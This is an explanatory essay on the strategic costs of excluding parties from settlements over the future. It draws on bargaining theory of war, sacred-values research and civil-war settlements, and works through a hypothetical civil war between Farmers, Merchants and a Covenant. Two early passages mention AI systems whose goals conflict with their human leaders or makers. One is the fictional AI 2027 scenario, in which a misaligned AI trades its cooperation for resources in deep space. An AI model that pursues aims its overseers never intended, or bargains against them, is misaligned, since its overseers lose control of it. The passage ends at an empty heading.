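# Strategic costs of excluding parties from bargaining over the future

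## The argument for giving rivals a share

Bargaining over the future is negotiation among groups with different values about who will control resources, institutions and powerful technologies in the long run, and what they will use them for. Its theory comes largely from the study of war and domestic politics, where states and factions divide territory, offices and money. Philosophers and AI researchers have since applied it to larger stakes, such as who settles other planets and what goals people give to very capable AI systems. In any of these settings, one party may have aims that the others find abhorrent. If the others exclude it instead of offering it something, they may cause the conflict they were bargaining to avoid.

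### Parties and shares

A value holder is any person, group, state or other agent that wants the future to go a particular way and can act on that wish. States are the familiar case. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal for a deal among all major world powers to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Movements and ideologies count too. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) describes a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would give up much of the wild to end the suffering in it. AI systems may also become value holders. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, points out that AI agents may have goals of their own that bring them into conflict with human leaders. In one ending of the fictional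 scenario *AI 2027*, the American side gives resources in deep space to a weaker Chinese AI, whose aims its makers never intended, in exchange for its cooperation.

In a hypothetical civil war, three factions, the Farmers, the Merchants and the Covenant, agree to an armistice and negotiate how to divide twelve provinces. The Covenant believes that unbelievers should have no legal rights, and it has several thousand armed followers. The Farmers and the Merchants take six provinces each, write a constitution that gives the Covenant no seats, and promise it nothing.

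A share is anything a bargain gives a party, such as provinces, money, offices, votes, a veto, or a guarantee that some of its aims will be met. The Covenant has none of these, so it is the excluded party. If it had received even a single valley where its members could live by their own customs, it would not count as excluded, even if it bitterly objected that the valley was too small.

### What the others can refuse

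The Farmers and the Merchants could have excluded one of the Covenant's values instead of the Covenant itself. The constitution would then forbid anyone to strip unbelievers of their rights, while Covenant members kept land and votes like everybody else. The philosopher Carlsmith draws roughly this line in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). He sees no ground for interfering with an imagined sect, kind and law-abiding, whose members mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips. He objects to sadists who want to use their own backyards as torture chambers, but his objection is to the torture and applies to anyone who wants to do it. A value can also be left out of a settlement even if nobody finds it abhorrent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future might be, describes a majority that bans something it has little use for but a minority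 prizes.

Excluding Covenant members entirely is in principle far harsher than banning one practice. Because of what they believe, they get nothing, not even farmland or a school to which nobody objects. But if they care only about ruling over unbelievers, a ban on that leaves them with nothing they value, and they have as much reason to resist as if they had received no land.

Negotiators can also exclude a party and still provide for it. One example is in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on a proposal to have a superintelligent AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. All living humans would have a say, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but animals would not. Animals could still end up safe, because few people would gain much from hurting them and a small minority that strongly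 objected ought to be able to prevent it. The reason for excluding them is partly strategic, since they neither sponsor the project nor get angry at the people running it. The entry gives the same reason for excluding the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who cannot complain.

A party in that position has a share, because a guarantee counts as one, but it has no vote to defend the guarantee. The lack of a vote might matter a great deal to the Covenant, although it doesn't affect how animals behave.

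### How an excluded party can respond

If the Covenant does not simply submit, it can fight the settlement, by open war, raids or sabotage.

It can also break rules it accepted earlier. Suppose it agreed under the armistice to hand over its artillery and admit inspectors. Once the constitution leaves it with nothing, it hides the guns and turns the inspectors away. Even if no battle follows, the Farmers and the Merchants must now enforce a promise they had been relying on.

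Or, if the Covenant learns during the talks that the others mean to shut it out, it can race to seize the capital before anyone signs. A party can race before there is any settlement, because it only has to expect exclusion. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, each assuming that the winner can then enforce its values everywhere. Yudkowsky (2004) had this response in mind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the paper behind the Arbital entry, when he listed among his design aims "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the AI's starting instructions.

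The difference in timing matters for any remedy. A province granted in the final treaty might well keep the Covenant from revolting but still come too late to stop it from marching on the capital during the talks.

### Five premises

The strategic argument for inclusion runs as follows.

1. The excluded party expects to do better by resisting than by submitting.
2. Its resistance can impose serious costs on the others.
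3. A share would change its conduct.
4. The share would cost the others less than the conflict.
5. Granting the share would not produce worse demands later.

If all five hold, the others should grant the party a share for the sake of their own aims, even if they see no merit in what it wants. Tomasik says explicitly that compromise benefits even someone who gives the other side's goals no weight or is worried about them.

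The first premise compares what the excluded party expects from fighting with what it expects from submitting. In Tomasik's calculation, losing is worth 0 and total victory 100, so a faction with probability *p* of winning expects 100*p* from fighting. One with a 20 per cent chance will therefore turn down any offer worth less than 20. Fighting also harms the faction, which lowers the figure, and the political scientist James Fearon included that harm in what became the standard model of war. Submission is usually worth more than nothing, since a Covenant farmer under Merchant rule still has a family and perhaps a farm. The premise is false wherever the party values that life more than its chance of winning. Evidence that excluded groups resisted no more often than included groups of equal strength would count heavily against it. Weakness alone would not refute it, because a party that overrates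 its chances may fight a hopeless war.

A token share also may not remove the motive for conflict. A commenter on Arbital's entry observed that the natural way to prevent conflict is to give each individual enough influence that nobody gains by defecting. Giving everyone alive an equal vote would fail that test because it would drastically cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

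The second premise needs its own support because a party can be eager to resist and still be harmless. The party must be able to do serious damage, even if it could not win. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor can revolt against a rich elite, and even a failed revolt destroys a significant part of the economy. Similarly, the Covenant may be able to burn the harvest even if it has no hope of taking the capital. The premise fails if a coalition can stop or absorb resistance without serious losses. In the extreme case, one party has a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all the others combined. Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on the parties having broadly comparable power.

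The third premise fails if the Covenant accepts a province and goes on fighting from it, which it might do for several reasons. Some aims have increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter *M*, guaranteed, is worth *M*²/4 to this agent, while a 50 per cent chance of all of it is worth *M*²/2, so it values the gamble twice as much. He thinks such agents are rare. Sacred values are a more common obstacle. People offered money to give up a holy site tend to become less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on some other sacred matter. Finally, a party that does not believe the promise has no reason to change its behaviour because of it.

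The fourth premise, that a party gives up little by granting its rivals a share, depends on how far the parties want different things. In Tomasik's example, each side has an even chance of winning everything, so each expects 50 points out of 100 from fighting. But the ecologists care most about species diversity and large animals, and the welfarists could concentrate on the insects and other creatures that the ecologists would miss least. He guesses that such a settlement might be worth 60 points to each side. The gain comes entirely from the difference in values, since the figures don't include any damage from war. If the ecologists instead have an 80 per cent chance of victory, fighting gives them an expected 80 points and the welfarists 20. Tomasik calculates that a settlement would give the ecologists about 88 points and the welfarists 34, using a standard rule that maximises the product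 of the two sides' gains over fighting and a trade-off curve chosen for illustration.

Some values take very few resources to satisfy. An egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself needs almost nothing on a cosmic scale. In an example from Forethought's essay, people with common-sense ideals get the Milky Way and utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible get every other reachable galaxy, so each group gets nearly all it could hope for. The same essay also describes two believers who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which deity to worship. No single activity serves both, so they have little to trade. When aims are opposed and neither side minds risk, the only benefit of a deal is avoiding the losses from fighting. The premise is then false if the fight would be short and the share large. It is also false if the share would do more damage, by the others' own values,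 than the war would. If the Covenant gets a province, unbelievers there lose their rights, and the Farmers and the Merchants have to count that along with the lost tax revenue.

The worse demands of the fifth premise could come from the Covenant itself, better armed once it has a province to tax, or from some fourth group that has watched it profit. An excluded party's resistance differs from a threat, which is a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would have no reason to do without the hope of getting something in return. The Covenant wants land and would fight for it even if fighting could not win concessions. A gang that burns barns only so that farmers will pay it to stop is making threats. Forethought gives the case of Alice, who does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. On views that weigh bad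 outcomes more heavily than good ones, using even a small fraction of the world's resources to carry out such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. If concessions teach people to make threats, they may do more harm than the peace they bring is worth. Refuting the premise, though, would require finding that demands rise more after a concession than after a refusal.

The size of the share also affects the premises in opposite ways. A bigger share is more likely to change the Covenant's conduct, but it requires giving up more and leaves the Covenant stronger in the next dispute. So the argument may hold for two provinces but fail for one or four.

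### The case for refusing anyway

Someone could accept all five premises and still give the Covenant nothing. Principled exclusion means refusing a party a share because of what it values or has done, whatever the consequences. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the philosopher Margalit (2009) describes compromises that one should never sign. His symbol for them is the Munich Agreement of 1938, which transferred part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany.

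One ground for this position is that the people harmed by granting a share are often not the people who grant it. The unbelievers in the Covenant's province had no part in the bargaining. Arbital's entry gives an extreme hypothetical case in which 90 per cent of humanity, even after long reflection, would happily own artificial people as slaves. Fairness to the 90 per cent cannot settle the matter, because fairness to the slaves weighs against it. A defender of the strategic argument can count the slaves' suffering as a harm under the fourth premise. The principled excluder replies that no one had the right to impose that suffering, which is a moral claim that calculations about conflict cannot refute.

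Another ground is that strategic bargaining rewards power, and sometimes malice. Tomasik concedes, with regret, that it rewards power. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital entry in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, shows how much it can reward malice. In the note's example, if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. One participant in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Each of the others expects at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the draw. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would give up everything to avoid it, and 1 per cent of the participants could take the entire future. Their leverage comes from their preferences alone, without bluffing or even making threats in the sense above.

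The obvious problem with excluding rivals on principle is that any party can do it. The Merchants and the Covenant find each other abhorrent, so each could exclude the other. In a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same job. He would never agree to include only Islam, so they tell him to include the whole world, and by the same reasoning they should do so themselves.

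Arbital's entry allows a narrower exclusion as a fallback. If a first attempt that counts everyone would lead to a terrible outcome, a second attempt leaves out the parts of people's wills that would act without any concern for others if given unchecked power. People excluded for this reason cannot consistently complain, because they were ready to do the same to others. The Covenant would plainly fail this test, and the Farmers and the Merchants might fail it too, because they used their power to give the Covenant nothing.

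## When a party with no share prefers to fight

Whether an excluded party resists depends on its reservation value, the least it will accept instead of fighting. This equals what it expects to win by fighting, minus the lives and resources it expects to lose. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the standard way to calculate this value for states, and the same calculation works equally well for a sect with several thousand armed followers.

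### The divisions that beat war

We treat the Farmers and the Merchants as a single coalition and set the total value of everything they dispute with the Covenant at 1. In a war, the Covenant wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting costs the Covenant *a* and the coalition *b*, whoever wins.

On average the Covenant gains *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 by fighting and loses *a*, so war is worth *p* − *a* to it, and it prefers any share *x* larger than that. War is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to the coalition and a deal leaves it with 1 − *x*, so it prefers the deal whenever *x* is smaller than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any division between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. Fearon calls this set of divisions the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so under these assumptions the range exists whenever *a* + *b*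 is greater than zero.

In his own example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less. Both expect to gain by fighting, but any split that gives each of them more than $30 would leave both better off. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to find a split they both preferred, as well as why each expected to gain by fighting.

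Excluding the Covenant amounts to offering it *x* = 0. It has reason to refuse only if *p* − *a* is greater than zero, that is, if its chance of winning exceeds its cost of war as a fraction of the stake. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and the war would cost it 0.10. Fighting is then worth 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 to it, so it will fight if a settlement gives it less than that. Three of the twelve provinces, or 0.25, would be enough. If the war would also cost the coalition 0.10, the coalition should prefer giving up those provinces to fighting, since it would concede as much as 0.40 to avoid a war.

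If the Covenant's chance of winning falls to 5 per cent and the cost of fighting stays at 0.10, fighting is worth −0.05 to the Covenant, so it would accept a settlement that gives it nothing. Its leaders may still demand a province and talk of war, but a coalition that knows the odds also knows that carrying out the threat would leave them worse off. The first premise of the argument for inclusion is therefore false in this case, as it would usually be for a party facing a far more powerful opponent.

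The cost is harder to judge than the odds, because *a* measures losses relative to how much the party wants the prize. Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from each other have high costs in this sense even if neither expects much damage. Zealots can have low costs even if they expect heavy damage. If ruling over unbelievers matters ten times as much to the Covenant as first assumed, the same casualties count for 0.01 instead of 0.10, and a 5 per cent chance of winning makes war worth 0.04. Intense belief is often part of why others fear a party enough to exclude it, and it also makes that party willing to fight at odds a moderate one would decline.

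Submission might also have a payoff below zero. If the new constitution closes the Covenant's schools and jails its preachers, the Covenant's members lose things they had before the bargaining began, and they may fight to keep them even with a 5 per cent chance of winning.

The result for weak parties also depends on who bears the cost of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) assumes that fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) and a losing party loses only the prize. With *p* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.10, fighting is worth 0.045, so a party with any chance of winning should refuse a zero share. Fearon's version seems closer to the situation of a small faction whose members would probably end up dead or in prison, while Powell's fits people who have little left to lose.

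### Offers that are too small

Both calculations assume each side knows the numbers. If the two players dividing $100 are each certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fully rational players would reach such different estimates only if each knew something the other did not, such as the quality of its own troops. Even players who agree about the odds may not know how much the other side is willing to suffer to win.

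Suppose the coalition cannot tell whether the Covenant is strong, with the 30 per cent chance, or weak, with the 5 per cent chance. An offer of 0.20 prevents war either way, if the Covenant accepts when it has nothing to gain by fighting, and leaves the coalition with 0.80. An offer of nothing leaves the coalition with 1 if the Covenant is weak. If the Covenant is strong, it leads to a war worth 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 to the coalition. A coalition that puts the chance of a strong Covenant at 40 per cent therefore expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 from excluding it, which is more than 0.80. So the coalition offers nothing and runs a 40 per cent risk of a war that a fifth of the stake would have prevented. It will make the offer only if it thinks the Covenant is more likely to be strong than weak. Fearon proves more generally that a side that can't learn its rival's costs, and doesn't fear war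 too much, will usually demand enough to create some risk of it.

A strong Covenant would like to announce its strength, but the coalition would learn nothing from this because a weak one would make the same announcement. Fearon recounts that in July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change minds in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved, but announcing this would have been useless because the Russians had no reason to believe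 it.

A party can persuade others of its strength and resolve by taking an action that a weak or half-hearted party would be unwilling to take. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that leaders would suffer for breaking. These signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

Neither Fearon nor Powell discusses a party barred from the talks, but their models suggest what it loses. Losing the chance to make speeches matters little, since unsupported claims carry little weight inside the room as well. Losing the chance to receive offers matters more. Powell describes bargaining in which an uncertain side makes a series of improving offers, and the less dissatisfied its rival is, the sooner the rival settles. If the Covenant turns down one province and then two, knowing that each refusal might bring on a war,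 the coalition learns something about what would satisfy the Covenant. A party that never receives an offer can't reveal its terms this way. It can still recruit, drill and raid, but to the coalition those actions look just like preparations for the war it fears. A mediator carrying offers back and forth would give the coalition much of the same information, even if the excluded party had no seat at the table.

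Ignorance about an opponent explains why wars start better than it explains why they last. Powell cites Fearon's later observation that in civil wars, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell attributes this persistence largely to shifts in power and to promises that a party will later want to break.

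### Prizes that cannot be split

To settle within the bargaining range, the parties must also be able to divide the stake finely enough. They can probably do this with twelve provinces, but perhaps not with a single throne or holy city. Fearon doubts that many stakes are truly indivisible, because states can usually add money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. More often, political obstacles prevent such deals. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and alternating the two candidates every few years would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home.

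Powell goes further and argues that indivisible goods never eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If the Covenant would win a war over a single holy city 30 per cent of the time, the two sides can instead draw lots at those odds. Both are then better off, because each has the same chance of getting the city and avoids the losses of fighting. Powell compares this to settling a lawsuit by binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial but helps only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He argues that the real difficulty with an indivisible prize is getting the loser of the draw to honour the result.

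The coalition might object to a lottery that could hand the unbelievers to the Covenant, but a war with the same odds would expose the unbelievers to the same danger.

Powell's argument also covers parties that prefer a gamble to a sure thing, such as Tomasik's imagined agent who values a happy brain by the square of its size. Suppose the Covenant likewise values a share *x* at *x*². With a 30 per cent chance of winning and a cost of 0.10, war is still worth 0.20 to it, but it now needs a share of about 0.45 to match that. The coalition, which values a share in proportion to its size, will concede at most 0.40. No division satisfies both, even though they can divide the prize as finely as they like. A lottery that gives the Covenant a 30 per cent chance of the whole prize does satisfy both, since it is worth 0.30 to the Covenant and 0.70 to the coalition, against 0.20 and 0.60 for war.

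Fearon doubts that many national leaders have been gamblers on this scale, with Hitler as a possible exception, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they already have. An excluded party may have neither, so this reason applies less strongly to its leaders.

### Sacred values

The lottery argument still depends on people weighing what they could win against what they could lose. People who hold something sacred refuse to do this, at least for that thing.

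Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this in a survey of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They first separated those who opposed compromise but might accept it if the benefit to their people were great enough from those who rejected it however great the benefit. These absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees.

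Each participant then responded to one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal was that Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank, a Palestinian state would be created, and Israel would take in no refugees. The second deal added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians instead gave up any claim to their right of return, which the wording described as sacred to them. This concession had little practical value, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

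The money made participants who were open to compensation less hostile to the deal, much as Fearon's model predicts. Among absolutists, it increased both anger and support for violent opposition. Even a promise of peace and prosperity, which replaced the money in some versions of the deal, had this effect.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When Israel offered one, the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by nearly half, as did the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, intense support for a violent response fell to about a quarter of its previous level when the Palestinians offered one. The participants did not think these deals were more likely to succeed, so greater trust in the outcome does not explain the change.

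These were answers to survey questions about imaginary treaties, and people who report anger in a survey may not take up arms. The deals also differed from the one the Covenant needs, because Ginges and colleagues offered people money to surrender something sacred, whereas a share might consist of all or part of the sacred thing itself. The experiments count against the idea that a coalition can keep the holy city and compensate for it with money.

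Later studies have mostly found the same backfire, though not everywhere. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, students at Indonesian religious schools became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when Ginges and Atran offered a material incentive. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) followed up a small first study with an online survey of 1,997 Iranians. One group of 1,418 considered a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. For the 14 per cent who held the programme sacred, adding either $40 billion or a threat of sanctions lowered approval and raised the anger they predicted among other Iranians. The sanctions result matters for exclusion because a coalition may hope to deter an excluded party by raising its cost of fighting. In the model, a higher cost always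 lowers the value of fighting, but people with sacred values may respond to the threat by becoming more determined to resist.

Dehghani and colleagues found no backfire when they asked a second group about nuclear weapons. But only 75 people in that group held the weapons sacred, and the difference between the energy and weapons results was not statistically significant. Researchers also found sacred values but no backfire among sectarians in Northern Ireland, where violence between the communities has fallen greatly, so the effect may depend on the conflict still being active.

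All of these studies come from overlapping groups of researchers. A separate team, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018), used different survey experiments in *Contested Ground* and found that a substantial part of Israel's Jewish population, including voters for centrist parties, valued the West Bank for intangible reasons. They conclude that such attachments considerably narrow the deals open to any Israeli leader. They measured why people valued the land, which leaves open whether payment would make those people angrier.

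A narrower range can still contain deals. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* compared 256 possible agreements using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular of these combined practical gains, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with open access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. But representative samples include many people who hold nothing in the dispute sacred, and a deal that most people like may still enrage the minority most willing to use violence.

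Fearon's model takes a party's values as given when bargaining starts, but exclusion may change them. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* draws on research which found that social exclusion drives people who identify strongly with their group to behave more extremely on its behalf. Snubbing an individual is much less serious than leaving a whole movement out of a constitution, so the finding may not apply here. If it does, a coalition could be wrong to expect even a weak party to accept exclusion. A Covenant with a 5 per cent chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.10 would have accepted a share of zero. If exclusion made it care five times as much about the prize, the same losses would count for only 0.02, and it would fight.

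## Why a promised share may not be believed

Suppose the coalition decides that excluding the Covenant is too dangerous and offers it three provinces, a settlement that both sides prefer to war. The Covenant may still refuse. The fighting before the armistice exhausted the coalition's army, but in a few years that army will have recovered and could take the provinces back. If the Covenant's leaders expect this, they have reason to fight while they still have a chance, even if the coalition's offer is sincere. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because at least one of them will later gain by breaking it.

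### The most a recovering side can promise

Powell derives a condition under which a commitment problem is certain to cause war. Two parties divide a stream of benefits, such as tax revenue, worth 1 in each period. Both value a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient parties. The whole stream is then worth *B* = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). By fighting in period *t*, party 1 could secure *M*₁(*t*) and party 2 could secure *M*₂(*t*). Here party 1 is the coalition, which is weak now and will be stronger in the next period, and party 2 is the Covenant.

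To prevent a war, the coalition must offer the Covenant at least *M*₂(*t*). It can hand over everything the country produces in this period, which is worth 1. The rest has to consist of promises, and the Covenant will not believe a promise that leaves the coalition with less than *M*₁(*t*+1), because the coalition could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. If *M*₂(*t*) is larger than this, the Covenant fights. Since 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, the condition can be rearranged as

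δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

Bargaining fails when the coalition's power grows in one period by more than the surplus the two parties save by not fighting, even if both sides know all the numbers.

In the simplest case of preventive war (war to forestall a loss of power), the coalition's chance of winning rises once, by *D*, and then stays constant. Fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits. For very patient parties, Powell's condition for war reduces to *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, any shift above 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 leads to war.

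Suppose the Covenant has a 40 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 10 per cent chance once the coalition has rebuilt its army, so *D* is 0.30. If the Covenant fights now, it can expect 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the revenue. Once the coalition has recovered, it could expect 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it would never leave the Covenant more than 0.28. The Covenant therefore attacks, although both sides would have done better with a permanent share for the Covenant between 0.32 and 0.52. If the Covenant's chance fell only to 20 per cent, the coalition could credibly promise it 0.36, and peace would be possible.

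Even 0.28 is a high estimate, because it assumes that the Covenant keeps everything that peace saves. By then war would be worth only 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the Covenant, and a coalition free to dictate terms would offer no more than that. Powell shows that when a side has less bargaining power, a smaller loss of strength is enough to make it prefer war. If the coalition dictated all later terms, a very patient Covenant would go to war to avoid a fall from 40 to 35 per cent. A party that the others had been ready to leave with nothing is probably close to this extreme.

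How quickly the coalition would recover also matters. If it needed thirty years, it could pay the Covenant well in the meantime, and most leaders would value those payments more than they feared poor terms in their grandchildren's time. Groups that care mainly about the distant future are harder to satisfy this way.

The coalition can have the same motive for war. If the Covenant is winning converts quickly, it can't commit to staying content with three provinces, and the coalition may attack before it grows. A share that itself strengthens the Covenant, such as a mountain pass, makes the problem worse.

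### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift because one side gives up the chance to attack by surprise. Suppose the Covenant wins with probability *p* + *f* if it attacks first and *p* − *f* if the coalition does. If the Covenant goes to the talks instead of attacking, the coalition can attack first, and the Covenant's chance of winning may fall by 2*f*. Powell replaces *D* with 2*f*, so patient parties fight if 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If *d* is 0.2, they fight when *f* exceeds 0.125.

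If *p* is 0.40 and *f* is 0.15, attacking first is worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 to the Covenant and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 to the coalition. Together they would need 1.04 to keep the peace, which is more than there is to divide. If *f* is only 0.10, they need 0.96 and can settle. Guerrillas are hard to surprise while scattered in the hills but become an easy target when they gather in a camp to hand in their rifles.

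### Guarding against a group for ever

Most models of war count the cost of fighting but treat standing armies as free. Powell drops this assumption and finds a separate route to war, which requires no shift in power at all. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the fractions of total resources that the two sides spend on arms in each period of peace. At least one of two very patient sides will prefer to attack if

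*d* < *m*₁ + *m*₂ + (1 − *d*)[*p*(*m*₁\*, *m*₂) − *p*(*m*₁, *m*₂\*)].

Here *p* is side 1's chance of winning with the given levels of arms, and an asterisk marks the spending a side would choose if preparing to attack. The bracket measures how much side 1's chances depend on which side arms for an attack. If the chances are the same either way, war occurs when fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend to deter each other, for example when *d* is 0.20 and arms take 0.22. Both would gain by disarming and sharing the savings, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

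President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter to his secretary of state, he worried that the cost of indefinite deterrence would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He asked whether duty to future generations might then require starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, and it paid for deterrence for decades.

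A coalition that excludes the Covenant may face a similar choice. Suppose the coalition controls 90 per cent of the country's resources and spends 15 percentage points of that on garrisons and inspectors to contain the Covenant, which leaves it 75 per cent. A campaign to destroy the Covenant would have a 95 per cent chance of success and ruin a fifth of the economy, so it is worth 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. On Powell's assumptions, a patient coalition attacks. Excluding the Covenant has therefore given the coalition a reason to eliminate it, and the Covenant's leaders, who can do the same calculation, may decide to strike early. The calculation includes only the coalition's losses, not the Covenant's dead.

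If guarding the Covenant took 10 per cent instead, the coalition would keep 0.80 and have no reason to attack. Many states contain small hostile groups with ordinary policing at far lower cost, and could exclude them indefinitely. Granting the Covenant a share saves the cost of guarding it only if it can then be safely left unguarded. If it keeps an army, the coalition has to give up the share and still pay for the garrisons.

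### Promises in civil wars

Governments at war with regional rebels are often in the coalition's position. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, models rebels who turn down regional autonomy because they expect the government to take it back when it regains strength. The model fits one pattern in his data on 128 civil wars. Wars were especially long where a minority on the periphery fought over land with state-supported migrants from the dominant ethnic group. A government under constant pressure to settle more migrants would struggle to make a believable promise to stop. But Fearon built the model to explain patterns he had already found in the data, and he regrets not setting aside some cases for a later test.

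Fearon also raised an objection to explanations of this kind. If distrust alone kept wars going, they should end only in victory or when some outside change makes a deal enforceable. Yet perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, and not all of these have outside guarantees. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007) therefore proposes a different reason to distrust an offer. Rebels who accept modest terms reveal that they are weak, and the government can then offer them less. Weak rebels foresee this and refuse, so the government can't use offers to find out how strong the rebels are. Instead, it fights for a while and makes a serious offer only if the rebels survive.

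Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, found nearly the opposite. In their model, the side making an offer may withdraw it after the other accepts, but it chooses not to, because its first offer was already the harshest that a weak opponent would take. One difference between the models is that Fearon's government can also learn from battles. It is therefore unclear how much a party risks by revealing weakness. Fey and colleagues hold the balance of power fixed, so their result does not remove the danger from a real loss of strength.

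### Outside guarantors

A peace settlement can cause that loss of strength. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, points out that two states can sign a treaty and keep their armies, whereas the two sides in a civil war normally have to merge or disband theirs. For a time, this leaves each side unable to survive an attack, with no neutral police or courts to protect it. She argues that talks fail more from fear of such an attack than from disagreement over terms, and that an outside power can remove this fear by protecting both sides until a new government and army exist.

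Walter tested this on 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. Outside powers guaranteed six settlements, and all six succeeded. Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, two ended in a successful settlement, in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had an organised partisan army to disband. Nobody negotiated in many of those 35 wars, so it is fairer to compare the six guaranteed settlements with the 11 unguaranteed wars that had formal talks, of which two were settled successfully.

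Guarantors may have picked wars that were about to end anyway. Walter answers with cases in which the parties agreed on political terms but the deal collapsed without protection. In Uganda in 1985, the parties settled how to share power and form a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force. These cases do not fully answer the objection, because countries may refuse to send troops when they expect a deal to fail. Her standard of success is also modest, since a settlement had to last only five years. She counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

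Later research supports the general claim. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review that Walter co-wrote, found that peacekeepers were strongly associated with less violence across many studies, though it acknowledged well-known problems in the evidence. *External intervention in civil wars* (2022), a thesis from King's College London, found that promising protection worked less well than deploying troops with a mandate to intervene.

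A guarantor must also be credible. According to Walter, it needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops stationed at the camps where fighters assemble. Even then, it may leave. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after foreign forces withdrew. Some writers hope that AI systems could one day enforce such contracts without abandoning them. If the coalition is stronger than every possible guarantor, no outsider can protect the Covenant from it.

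### Shares that are hard to take back

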